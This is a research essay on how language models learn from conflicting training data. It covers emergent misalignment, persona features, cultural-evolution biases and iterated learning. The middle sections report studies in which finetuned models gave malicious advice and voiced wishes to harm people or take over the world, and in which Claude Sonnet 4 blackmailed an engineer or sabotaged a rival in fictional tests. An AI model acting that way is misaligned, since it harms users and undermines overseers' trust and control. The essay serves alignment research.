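A model may also fail to learn from contradicting text. In tests by Pan and colleagues, models often gave only one of two reputable accounts, and size helped less than it first appears. Between the smallest and largest Qwen3.5 models, the share of questions with both answers rose from 2% to 32%, but the share with only one rose from 17% to 59%. For 206 of the 1,094 questions, none of the 32 models gave every account. Because both accounts are reputable, the results don't show that models prefer false ones. But if a model has retained only a false account, the other can no longer serve as evidence against it.

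## Are values learned more readily when one character carries them?

Values affect conduct in many situations, unlike a single false claim such as a wrong number of arrests. Someone who deliberately gives dangerous medical advice would probably cheat a customer too, so evidence of one makes the other easier to predict. If training favours consistent content, a model might learn a set of behaviours more easily when one kind of character would show all of them. Most of the relevant evidence comes from finetuning, and the best-known experiment trained a model on faulty computer code.

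### Bad habits that spread

The first report of emergent misalignment came in 2025, when Betley and colleagues finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and expressed desires to harm people or take over the world.

Frequency matching doesn't predict this, because the training data contained no questions about ruling the world. The model could have fitted every example by writing insecure code and otherwise behaving as before.

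In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI with incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They tested each finetuned model on 44 prompts. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Training on incorrect advice produced broad misalignment in every field, while training on correct advice produced none. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones.

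*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, produced the effect in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. It also introduced datasets that left 99% of a model's answers coherent, compared with 67% in earlier work. Coherence matters because a damaged model can give alarming answers without having acquired any consistent values. The measured rates still call for some caution, because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which they changed substantially when different judges scored the same answers.

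### The general and the narrow solution

The most direct evidence on ease of learning comes from *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy* (2025). Turner, Soligo and colleagues used 6,000 examples of bad medical advice to try to teach a model that one bad habit and nothing else.

| Training data | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
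| Bad medical advice only | About 60% | About 40% |
| The same, diluted 1:12 with good advice on other subjects | Under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice, with a penalty for changes elsewhere | Up to 65% | 0% |

Dilution failed because the model either learned both to give bad medical advice and to be misaligned in general, or learned neither. It was already misaligned in general when bad advice made up a sixth of the data. The third method worked. It penalised any divergence from the original model's probabilities on non-medical questions, which forced the model to confine the change to medicine.

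Turner and colleagues could then compare a general solution, in which the model misbehaves everywhere, with a narrow one, in which it misbehaves only on medical questions. They trained both with each of three methods. One method added a single vector to the model's activations, and the other two used LoRA adapters (small sets of extra parameters) of different sizes.

The researchers defined efficiency as achieving a low loss with a small change to the model. They scaled each learned change by a range of factors and measured the loss on the medical training data at each size. The narrow solution typically needed a larger change to reach its lowest loss, and even then its loss was higher than the general solution's.

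To measure stability, they replaced part of each learned change x with noise y at right angles to it:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y

For example, at ε = 0.6 the result keeps 80% of the original change and adds 60% of the noise. The narrow solution's loss rose faster than the general solution's in all three set-ups.

In a final test, they started from the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training on bad medical advice. The model drifted back to the general solution and became broadly misaligned.

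The extra penalty on the narrow solution helps explain the difference in loss, since an added constraint usually makes a model fit its training data less well. The drift is harder to explain this way. Once the penalty was removed, the model could have improved its fit to the medical examples while behaving normally elsewhere, but it didn't. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also looked for alternatives by varying the learning schedule in one such experiment. They found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well and left the model better behaved in general.

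The one exception was training for many passes over very few examples (about four for the smallest adapter), which could produce a narrow solution without a penalty. These models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some of them gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin. With so few examples, memorising them may be easier than changing the model's general behaviour.

### Why would the narrow solution cost more?

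A model that misbehaves only on medical questions has to distinguish them from other questions. Discussing the results, one of the researchers suggested that misclassified questions could account for the higher loss, because cross-entropy loss penalizes confident errors heavily.

Suppose the general model gives the bad answer in the training data a probability of 0.8 every time. Its average loss is 0.22. The narrow model gives that answer 0.9 on the 95% of questions it recognises as medical, and 0.01 on the rest. The narrow model does better on nearly every question, and its average probability is higher (0.86), but its average loss is also higher (0.33).

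A reader objected that language models are very good at recognising medical questions. Another replied that even slight uncertainty about whether the rule applies lowers the probability of the bad answer. Pain in the jaw, for example, could be a matter for a dentist. The general model does not have to determine whether a question is medical. This explanation is a version of simplicity bias, in which a rule without a condition is favoured over the same rule with one. The researchers had not yet tested it.

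"Behave badly" is a simpler rule than "give bad medical advice" only if the model already groups bad medicine, insecure code and bank robbery together. If pretraining had stored them separately, the general rule would be longer than the narrow one. Simplicity therefore leaves open the larger question of why the model groups them together.

Models can also become broadly misaligned without training on written examples of bad advice. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives only a score. They rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for incorrect answers, and it became broadly misaligned in many of the fields they tested. This is evidence against a reader's suggestion about the model finetuned on bad medical advice. GPT-4o wrote that advice under a two-sentence instruction to be subtly misaligned, and the reader suggested that the finetuned model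 simply learned the equivalent of the instruction. A score carries far less information than a written answer, so broad misalignment must have been easy to reach from what the model already contained.

### Villains and satirists from pretraining

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the effect inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a few active features from a large set (here, 2.1 million). They trained it on activations from pretraining text, then checked which features became more active after GPT-4o was finetuned on bad advice. From the thousand most promising features, they picked the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

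The "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it suppressed misalignment in the finetuned models. Its activity also separated all the misaligned models examined from the aligned ones. Some of the models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned other characters in their written reasoning, including a "bad boy persona".

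Several of the other features concerned sarcasm. This makes sense if the model is predicting what kind of person is speaking, since someone who recommends never seeing a doctor may well be joking. Models trained on absurd advice had more active sarcasm features and gave more satirical answers, while subtle errors activated a feature for understatement. The character a model learns therefore depends on what sort of person would give the answers in its training data. But no single feature reproduced the behaviour of any finetuned model, so "one character" is a simplification.

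Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model many personas, including bad ones. On their account, finetuning on bad advice strengthens the personas that would give it, because this lowers the loss, and the model takes on those personas' other habits too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origins of persona features. In four open models, they found features that could induce misalignment in up to 62% of answers. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

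The harmful finetuning also weakens the original character. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found features that became less active during this training. Restoring some of them made the models behave well again, but reducing many of the most effective ones in a good model did little to make it behave badly.

### Guessing who is speaking

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, turn this into a general account of finetuning. They predict that training on an example will make the assistant more like the sort of character who would give the example's answer to its prompt. This applies even when the answers are harmless, and they mention a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889.

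In a more troubling example from December 2025, Betley and colleagues finetuned a model on facts that were each harmless but all matched one person, and the model adopted that person's outlook. The facts contained no bad conduct to imitate, so the outlook must have come from what the model had already learned about the person. But a model can identify a person without reliably using that identity, as happened in Wen and colleagues' test with facts about Hitler.

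The account also explains why inoculation prompting can prevent emergent misalignment. In this method, researchers keep the insecure code in the training data but change the user's request to ask for it explicitly. The resulting model does not become broadly misaligned. According to Marks and colleagues, this is because supplying insecure code on request is not evidence of malice.

Inoculation fits the narrow-solution account equally well. An explicit request for insecure code is an unmistakable cue, so a model can learn to write such code only when asked, with little risk of error, whatever kind of character it infers.

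### One direction, or resemblance to the training data?

Soligo and colleagues suggested that models misaligned by different datasets share a single direction in their activations. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this on a wider range of data. The directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.77. The similarity between the directions from bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04, so those two were almost unrelated.

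They also tried to repair a model trained on bad medical advice by removing each direction from its activations. Removing the model's own direction cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction taken from an insecure-code model raised the rate to 15.3%. Some training datasets, probably those with a similar format, therefore share a direction, but a shared direction can't be the general explanation.

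Their own explanation is that misbehaviour spreads to prompts that resemble the training data. Before any finetuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the training data in the original model's activations. After finetuning, the model gave more harmful answers to closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. That figure somewhat overstates the relationship, because it comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and from the layer that gave the best result. Presenting the same content as code instead of advice also cut misalignment by about half on average.

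They compared this pattern with ordinary role-play in four models. Models instructed to be evil were harmful on all sorts of prompts, and their harmfulness had no consistent relationship to distance. After finetuning on insecure code, harmfulness clearly declined with distance in all four models. They conclude from this that emergent misalignment is not the adoption of a general evil persona.

This is strong evidence against the idea that finetuning switches one character off and another on, but weaker evidence against a gradual version of the persona account. Finetuning might strengthen a bad character mainly in contexts that resemble the training data and leave the old assistant dominant elsewhere. Resemblance doesn't explain everything, though. Adding a few random tokens to a prompt or paraphrasing it could considerably change how harmful the answers were, and distance from the training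 data did not reliably predict these changes.

Different traits may spread in different ways. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), an unsafe persona spread further to new subjects when training changed a model's earlier layers than when it changed the later ones. Sycophancy appeared in new subjects almost as often as in the trained subject, whichever layers changed. Traits can also cross from one character to another. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) cites a case at OpenAI in which a quirk trained into one persona appeared throughout a deployed model.

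The single shared direction has the least support of the three explanations. The other two fit together, since a change in character can be the simpler function if pretraining has already grouped the conduct that goes with it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which included emergently misaligned models, reports that finetuning reuses the functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. This supports the idea that finetuning draws on what the model has already learned, but it doesn't show that this learning is organised by character rather than by topic and format.

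### Can good character spread in the same way?

Recovery from emergent misalignment can be quick. Wang and colleagues took a model misaligned by insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, although it was unrelated to code. Some of this speed may be an artefact. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), recovery also seemed almost immediate at first, but this was mainly due to a difference in answer length.

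Returning a model to its old character is also easier than improving that character. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tried to improve their Claude Sonnet 4 model, which in fictional tests sometimes blackmailed an engineer or sabotaged a rival's work to reach its goals. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant did nothing wrong reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%.

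They then generated new answers in which the assistant explained its ethical reasoning, and the rate of misconduct fell to about 3%. The most efficient data consisted of conversations in which the user, rather than the assistant, faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced misconduct to about 1%, as did 85 million tokens of scenarios like the test. The advice data also produced better results on a broad audit of the model's behaviour, where direct training on the test scenarios had not reduced misconduct.

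A little bad advice changed a model a lot, while thousands of good refusals barely did. This may be partly because each piece of bad advice gives more evidence about the speaker's character. Suppose a malicious character gives bad medical advice 90% of the time and a careful assistant does so 1% of the time. One piece of bad advice then raises the odds that the speaker is the malicious character rather than the careful one by a factor of 90. Suppose also that one assistant never blackmails and another does so 22% of the time. Both usually refuse, so a refusal raises the odds of the first by a factor of only 1.28. It would take about 18 refusals to give as much evidence as one piece of bad advice.

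Ten thousand refusals should still have been decisive by that reasoning, so the persona account doesn't fully explain the result. The refusals were typical of what Claude already wrote, so it already gave them a high probability and there was little for training to correct. Answers with unusually careful reasoning reveal more about the character and differ more from what Claude would have written.

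Kutasov and colleagues also used synthetic-document finetuning, but to teach character instead of false facts. Their documents discussed Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), and their stories showed AI systems behaving well, though none was specifically about blackmail. Training on a large mixture of the documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers don't know which features of the stories matter, and think that any stories about kind and ethical AI might work.

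In one test, the model misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario was called something other than Claude, which suggests that its good conduct was partly tied to the name. After training on the documents, the model still gave different answers about what Claude believes and what it believes itself. If a model learns values through a character, it may not keep them when it is given another part to play.

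In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave them identical finetuning. The models could still end up with different values, so what they learned from the same examples of conduct depended on what they had read about the character beforehand.

### Where character training fails to carry over

OpenAI had less success with documents. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, its researchers took a pretrained model and trained it on documents about misaligned AI before the later stages of training. The model behaved worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after reinforcement learning taught it to reason. In more realistic tests, models trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same as those trained on documents about misaligned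 AI.

Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that their improvements survived reinforcement learning. The two results are less contradictory than they seem, because their Anthropic experiment used reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, which would reinforce a good character. Training on reasoning would not necessarily do so. The two experiments also used different documents and models.

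Good results haven't been the norm at Anthropic either. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov's 10,000 refusals are an example from a study that otherwise reports success. Any theory that training always favours the general solution has to explain why these attempts stayed narrow.

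On the persona account, a model learns conduct more readily when it fits a character the model can already predict, whether that character is good or bad. Pretraining text contains many stories about villains and about admirable AI, and either kind can supply such a character. A model that learns to give bad medical advice can also start giving bad advice on other subjects.

Pretraining also differs from finetuning in that the model has to predict many characters. Betley's 6,000 finetuning examples all showed one assistant behaving badly, so changing that assistant's character improved the prediction of every example. Pretraining text includes villains in thrillers and careful doctors in medical journals, and the model can keep both characters and use the context to choose between them, without giving either one's values more weight. The general solution is easier to learn when the model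 groups different kinds of bad conduct together, but this grouping may also be less settled during pretraining than results from finished chat models suggest, since training on insecure code did not misalign all of Wen and colleagues' saved versions.

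## Is this a content bias of the kind human learners have?

People also learn most of what they know from others who disagree with each other. Researchers on cultural evolution, who study how ideas and practices spread, have classified the biases that lead learners to adopt one alternative over another. The standard scheme goes back to Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*. In *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, Henrich and McElreath (2003) divide these biases into content biases, which depend on the idea itself, and context biases, which depend on who holds it or how many people do.

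Suppose a young hunter has to choose between a blowgun and a bow:

| Bias | What influences the learner | A reason to choose the blowgun |
|---|---|---|
| Content, or direct, bias | The idea itself | It brings home more game |
| Success or prestige bias | Who holds the idea | The most admired hunter uses one |
| Conformity bias | How common the idea is | Most of the village uses one |

A learner with none of these biases would copy a villager at random, and so choose each weapon as often as the village uses it, which is called frequency matching. A conformist copies the majority more often than its share of the village, and this can be a good strategy. In Henrich and McElreath's example, each villager has a 60% chance of noticing that blowguns do slightly better, and someone who copies the majority of ten villagers picks the blowgun 75% of the time. Greedy decoding makes a language model's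 answers conformist in the same way, and conformity fails in both cases when the sources share an error.

Content biases don't always favour what is true or useful. People prefer steel axes to stone ones because steel cuts down trees with less work, but they may also find ghosts easy to believe in because of some accidental feature of how minds work. People who choose the worse axe can correct their mistake after using it, whereas a language model in pretraining can test a claim only against more text.

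### Choosing a version or rebuilding it

The three biases are all ways of choosing among existing versions of an idea. The anthropologist Dan Sperber and his colleagues think learners more often rebuild ideas for themselves. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives the example of a student whose lecturer misspells a word. The student writes the correct spelling in her notes, although the lecturer never gave it. When many learners alter what they receive in the same direction, their versions converge on certain forms, called attractors, even if nobody copies accurately.

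Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015) argue in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* that the two camps differ mostly in emphasis. Boyd and Richerson had already described guided variation, in which learners modify an idea before passing it on, and Acerbi and Mesoudi consider this the same as attraction in the narrow sense. Content bias only changes how common existing versions of an idea are, whereas guided variation can produce a new one.

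Language models can choose among answers that appeared in their training text, as when they give the year a bridge opened, or construct an answer, as when they solve a new arithmetic problem.

### The equal-exposure test

To demonstrate a content bias, an experimenter must present two ideas equally often, from equally good sources, and show that learners adopt one more often because of its content. Krestnikov came close with 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one, in the same format and with no named source. In one version the errors were random, with an average of twelve possible wrong answers to each problem. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed one false rule. A model that matched frequencies would have a correct share of 50% in both versions.

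A model with 86 million parameters had a correct share of 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against the false rule. The second figure was just below 50% because the false answers were slightly shorter. Against random errors, the right answer was preferred in 87.4% of pairwise comparisons, so mass splitting made the preference look about four times as large as it was. When Krestnikov included four random errors for every correct solution, the model's correct share was 36.1%, compared with the 20% that frequency matching would have given.

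Smaller models showed no preference for the correct answers to these problems, although the measure understates their performance because these models give some probability to wrong answers that never appeared in training. On a second set of problems, a model with 12 million parameters did show the preference.

Krestnikov also tested models with between 418 million and 3 billion parameters on problems that were not in their training data. They were correct on 54.5% to 56.8% of these problems after training with random errors, and on about 50% after training with a false rule. The models had no copies of these answers to choose from, so the preference for correct answers after training with random errors is closer to attraction than to content bias in the strict sense.

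A preference for learnable rules therefore passes the equal-exposure test, at least in small models trained on mathematics. But the models favour answers they can predict from the question, whether or not those answers are true. In another experiment, the wrong answer depended on a single digit in the problem, a pattern the models could learn, and the share of correct answers fell to between 43% and 45%. The models still gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong answer the pattern produced, so they may only have become less confident in the right one.

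One result doesn't fit. When a false rule simply added the same number to the first multiplication in each problem, the 86-million-parameter model still favoured the right answer, with a correct share of 55.6%. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

A sceptic could object that the exposure wasn't equal. Each answer appeared once, but thousands of solutions followed the true rules, while a random error might appear in only one. If we count rules instead of answers, the model is just favouring the more common pattern. This would also explain why the preference disappeared with the false rule, which had as many examples as the true one.

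Acerbi and Mesoudi describe a similar difficulty with human culture. Someone who retells Cinderella in new words preserves the plot but changes the sentences, so whether the story has survived intact depends on whether we count plots or sentences. Something must still lead a language model, though, to treat thousands of different solutions as examples of one rule. That depends on the content of the solutions, so it is reasonable to call the preference a content bias, although a very abstract one.

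### Trust and agreement

Trust in source markers is a context bias. In the experiments with invented newspapers, the conflicting facts were interchangeable, and only the sources' records differed. The closest human equivalent is a preference for copying successful people. Henrich and McElreath point out that it is often unclear whether people succeed because of how they farm, cook or make sacrifices to the spirits, so others may copy all three. A model could make the same kind of mistake if it favours a source's claims about tunnels because of that source's record on bridges. Inferring a persona is harder to classify, because it need not affect which claims a model learns.

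A preference for claims repeated in many documents depends on frequency, so it fails the equal-exposure test. In one of Krestnikov's experiments, the smallest model ranked the false answer above the true one in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the training solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. Mass splitting can't explain this result, because each problem had only one false answer.

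Favouring claims that agree with existing knowledge does count as a content bias. Henrich and McElreath include cases where someone adopts an idea because it "fits together" with one they already hold. Slocum and colleagues' experiments show a similar bias in a language model. They implanted each claim with the same number of documents, of similar kinds, but the model's belief in a false law of gravity was more brittle than its belief in a golfer's invented decision. The model resisted the false law because of what it had learned from earlier text, so this bias partly reflects how often claims appeared in that text. Human content biases can also be learned from the surrounding culture.

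### Is the bias built into the objective?

Frequency matching minimises the loss, so the loss alone can't explain why a model favours learnable rules. A model with a correct share of 59% on every problem would have a loss about 0.024 bits per answer higher than a frequency-matching model. Minimising the loss therefore weakly discourages this preference.

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) shows that pretraining loss alone does not determine how well a model performs on later tasks. Models with the same loss, and even the same architecture, performed differently depending on the training algorithm, and larger models did better than smaller ones with the same loss.

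Researchers at first attributed simplicity bias mainly to the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters. According to *SimBa* (2024), they thought that noise in stochastic gradient descent steered networks towards flatter regions of the loss, which tend to correspond to simpler functions. The choice of optimiser does affect the bias. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), small networks trained with plain gradient descent separated two classes of points with a straight boundary, while those trained with Adam, a popular alternative, learned a curved one closer to the best possible. Krestnikov trained his models with a version of Adam, so their preference for learnable rules does not depend on plain gradient descent.

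Much of the bias also comes from the architecture, as the experiments with random parameters suggested. *SimBa* lists normalisation layers and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, among the contributing components. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) cites experiments by Chiang and colleagues in which networks still generalised to new data when the researchers replaced gradient descent with other methods, such as sampling random starting parameters.

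Architecture may also have affected Krestnikov's results. After training with random errors, a 413-million-parameter model with the older GPT-2 design had a correct share of 51.2% on new problems, compared with 56.8% for a model of nearly the same size with the newer Qwen3 design. The GPT-2 model also gave more probability to wrong answers than the Qwen3 model did after training on correct solutions only, so part of the gap may reflect a difference in competence.

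Limited capacity is a poor explanation for these results. Recording which of twelve errors went with each of 5,000 problems takes about 18,000 bits. Even at one bit per parameter, the 86-million-parameter model could store more than four thousand times as much, although it may not have trained for long enough to memorise the errors. The preference also did not weaken as model size increased from 418 million to 3 billion parameters. Capacity probably matters more in ordinary pretraining.

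The structure of the data has the clearest effect. In nearly all of Krestnikov's experiments, replacing random errors with a single false rule removed the preference for truth, with the loss, optimiser and architecture unchanged.

One can still argue that the bias is part of next-token prediction. A model can lower its loss on unfamiliar problems by learning a rule, but not by memorising random errors. Developers also always minimise the loss using a particular network and optimiser, so if every practical combination favours learnable rules, the preference comes with the method.

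However, this reasoning applies equally to false rules. It explains why training finds rules, but not why a model should give the true one more than its share of the probability. Krestnikov concludes that the objective in his experiments contains no inherent "truth compass". The evidence supports him, because whether the extra probability goes to the truth depends on the learner and on how the errors are arranged.

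### Repetition and belief in people

A claim that is easy for people to process isn't necessarily true either. Psychologists have found that people tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before. They call this the illusory truth effect.

Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested whether repetition makes obscure trivia seem truer. They chose statements that other people were unsure about. Half were false, such as the statement that a galactic year takes 2,500 terrestrial years. Participants first sorted 64 statements by topic, then rated some of these along with new ones immediately and after a day, a week and a month. On a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true), the 567 participants included in the analysis gave repeated statements an average of 4.52 and new ones 4.14. The difference shrank as the delay increased.

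Repetition seems to increase belief in false statements about as much as in true ones. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. After correcting for possible publication bias, they found that repetition raised truth ratings by about 0.37 standard deviations. The estimates were 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

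The leading explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims* notes that a coherent argument is also easier to process, and that people are poor at telling where the ease comes from. But the evidence that ease in general increases belief is weaker than the evidence that repetition does. According to *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, experiments that made statements easier or harder to read by changing their visual contrast have had mixed results.

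Relying on familiarity can be sensible. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* argues that people often seek out reliable sources, so a claim they have met before may be more likely to be true. Advertisers can exploit this by repeating misleading claims. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that more repetitions increased belief. The repetitions added no independent evidence for the statements, just as sixty documents copied from one guidebook add none about the bridge.

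People do seem better than language models at using cues that a claim is false. In Ye and colleagues' analysis, such cues during the first exposure reversed the usual effect of repetition on average, so that people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. Corrective feedback and unreliable sources seemed to work better than simple labels, though few studies had tested each kind of cue. In Slocum and colleagues' work, such cues often failed to stop models from treating the claims as true.

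Asking people to judge a statement's truth when they first read it also cut the effect to about 0.10 standard deviations, but next-token training includes no such step.

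## What happens to content that is learned and passed on many times?

In Krestnikov's main experiment, a model trained on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, and the share of right answers it gave was 59% when the errors were random. If a second model trained on the first one's text, a third on the second's, and so on, and each raised the odds of a right answer by the same factor, the share would reach 86% with the fifth model and 97% with the tenth. When the errors all followed a single false rule, a slight bias towards shorter answers brought the share to 48.8%, and ten rounds of that bias would reduce it to 38%.

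The factor would probably change along the way (it was larger when correct solutions were rarer), so these figures only illustrate how quickly a small bias can add up. Researchers who study the evolution of language have worked out where such a process ends. They call it iterated learning, in which each learner trains on the previous learner's output.

### Why a chain forgets its first speaker

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed chains of learners who follow Bayes' rule. Each learner starts with a prior, which is a probability for every possible language before hearing any of it. Hearing some data, d, raises the probability of the languages that would have made d likely. In the simplest case, the learner then picks a language at random according to these updated probabilities and uses it to produce data for the next learner.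 If one learner speaks language j, the chance that the next one speaks language i is

P(i | j) = Σ P(i | d) P(d | j),

summed over all the data d that the first learner might produce. P(d | j) is the chance that a speaker of j produces d, and P(i | d) is the chance that someone who hears d adopts i.

Take two languages, a regular one with a prior of 0.85 and an irregular one with a prior of 0.15. They have no items in common, and each speaker passes on a single item. One time in five, noise turns it into an item from the other language. Suppose the first speaker uses the irregular language. If the learner hears an irregular item, Bayes' rule gives the regular language a probability of

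(0.2 × 0.85) / (0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.59.

If noise produces a regular item, the learner adopts the regular language with a probability of 0.96. The first learner's overall probability of adopting it is 0.8 × 0.59 + 0.2 × 0.96, or 66%. The probability rises to 81% for the second learner and 84% for the third, then settles at 85%. In a chain that starts with the regular language, it falls from 88% to 86% and then to 85%.

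Griffiths and Kalish prove that the chain converges on the prior whatever the languages are and however much data each learner receives. If speakers' languages are distributed according to the prior, their data will be distributed as the prior predicts. When learners update on such data and then each sample a language, the languages they choose will again be distributed according to the prior. Any other distribution moves towards the prior, because the first speaker's data enter the chain only once, while the prior affects every step.

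Giving each learner more data slows the process but doesn't change the final result. If each speaker in the example passes on ten items, a chain that starts with the irregular language takes about ten learners to get halfway to 85%. The proof also requires that every language can eventually give rise to every other. If there were no noise and the two languages shared no items, no learner could mistake one for the other, and the chain would keep the first speaker's language forever.

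Solomonoff's ideal learner eventually overcomes its preference for short programs because it keeps receiving evidence from the same source. In a chain of learners, however, each one gets new evidence about the previous learner but none about the original source.

Griffiths and Kalish explain that the prior covers everything that affects how easily a learner adopts a hypothesis, including limited memory and knowledge from other subjects, and they warn against treating it as innate. For a language model, the prior would include the network's simplicity bias and what the model learned earlier in training.

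### Learners who pick the likelier language

The outcome changes if each learner always adopts the language that seems more probable. In the example, a learner who sees an irregular item still gives the regular language a 59% probability, so the chain is 100% regular from the first learner onwards.

This depends on the noise being greater than the prior probability of the irregular language. With less noise, one irregular item is enough to make the irregular language more probable. Each learner then goes along with whichever item it hears, and the prior has no influence at all:

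| Prior for the regular language | Noise | Regular in the long run, if learners sample | Regular in the long run, if learners pick the likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 20% | 85% | 100% |
| 0.85 | 10% | 85% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 75% | 50% |

A bias much weaker than a prior of 0.85 can still have a strong effect when the languages overlap. Suppose that half of all items are the same in both languages and that the noise is 5%. A shared item gives the learner no evidence, so after seeing one, a learner who picks the likelier language chooses the one it already favoured, however slightly. By Griffiths and Kalish's formula, the regular language then settles at about 95%, whether its prior was 0.51 or 0.94.

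In *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths found the same amplification with more languages. Each language put four meanings into up to four classes, and a fully regular language put them all into one class. The prior gave each fully regular language a probability of 0.58% and each fully irregular one 0.34%. The four fully regular languages, out of 256 possible languages, together had about 2% of the prior probability. When learners picked the most probable language after hearing three examples, that share eventually rose to 84%. With ten examples, it rose to 58%. The strength of the bias often made no difference, as long as the prior ranked regular languages first.

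Irregular forms survived best for meanings that came up often. English has the same pattern, since its ten most common verbs are all irregular in the past tense. A learner can work out a regular form from other examples, but can learn an irregular one only if somebody uses it. The same might be true of factual exceptions. A chain of learners could remember that the platypus lays eggs but forget that the echidna does too, because people mention it less often.

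Language models don't fit neatly into either group. Griffiths and Kalish note that training a neural network by gradient descent can be interpreted as picking the most probable hypothesis. But they also show that a learner who averages over all its hypotheses produces the same chain of data as one who samples. A model that settles on one rule should behave more like the first kind of learner, and one that hedges between rules more like the second. (This is a separate matter from greedy decoding, which comes after the model has learned.)

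Real chains also involve more than one kind of learner. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* describes work by Navarro and colleagues on chains that mixed learners with different biases, where the stronger biases prevailed. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* (Smith, Perfors and colleagues, 2017) concludes that weak biases can build up over repeated transmission, but that a language's structure doesn't follow straightforwardly from its learners' biases.

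### People learning an alien language

Kirby, Cornish and Smith ran such chains with people in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2008). The researchers made up an "alien" language with a random word for each of 27 pictures, which combined three shapes, three colours and three kinds of movement. Each participant studied the words for about half the pictures, then had to name all 27. Those answers became the language that the next participant studied. The experiment had four chains of ten people, and nobody knew that the words came from another participant.

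The languages became much easier to learn. The average copying error fell by 0.75 between the first and last generations, on a scale from 0 (identical words) to 1 (completely different words). Some late participants reproduced the previous person's language perfectly, including words they had never seen.

They could do so because the number of distinct words had fallen from 27 to between two and five. In one chain, everything that moved horizontally was "tuge" and everything that spiralled was "poi", while bouncing objects had different names according to their shape. In all four chains the words no longer distinguished colours, and one participant said afterwards that colour was not important to these aliens.

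In a second experiment, if a word stood for several pictures, the researchers removed all but one of those pictures from the next person's lesson. Participants didn't know about this, and their task was unchanged. The final languages had between 12 and 23 words. They still became easier to learn (the error fell by 0.43), but this time because their words were built from parts. In one language, a typical word had one part for colour, one for shape and one for movement.

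Communication can act as the filter. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, describes a 2015 experiment in which pairs of people learned a language and then used it in a game. One player had to name a picture so that the other could pick it out from several. Each picture had one of three shapes and one of four textures. When the researchers passed each pair's language on to a new pair, the words developed one part for the shape and another for the texture. When the same pair kept playing, the words stayed arbitrary and the language hardly changed.

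Learning alone therefore favoured languages with few distinctions, while communication alone preserved distinctions but did not make them easier to learn. A computer simulation by the same team produced the same three outcomes. The simulated learners had only a general preference for short descriptions, so the results need not depend on the participants' knowledge of English.

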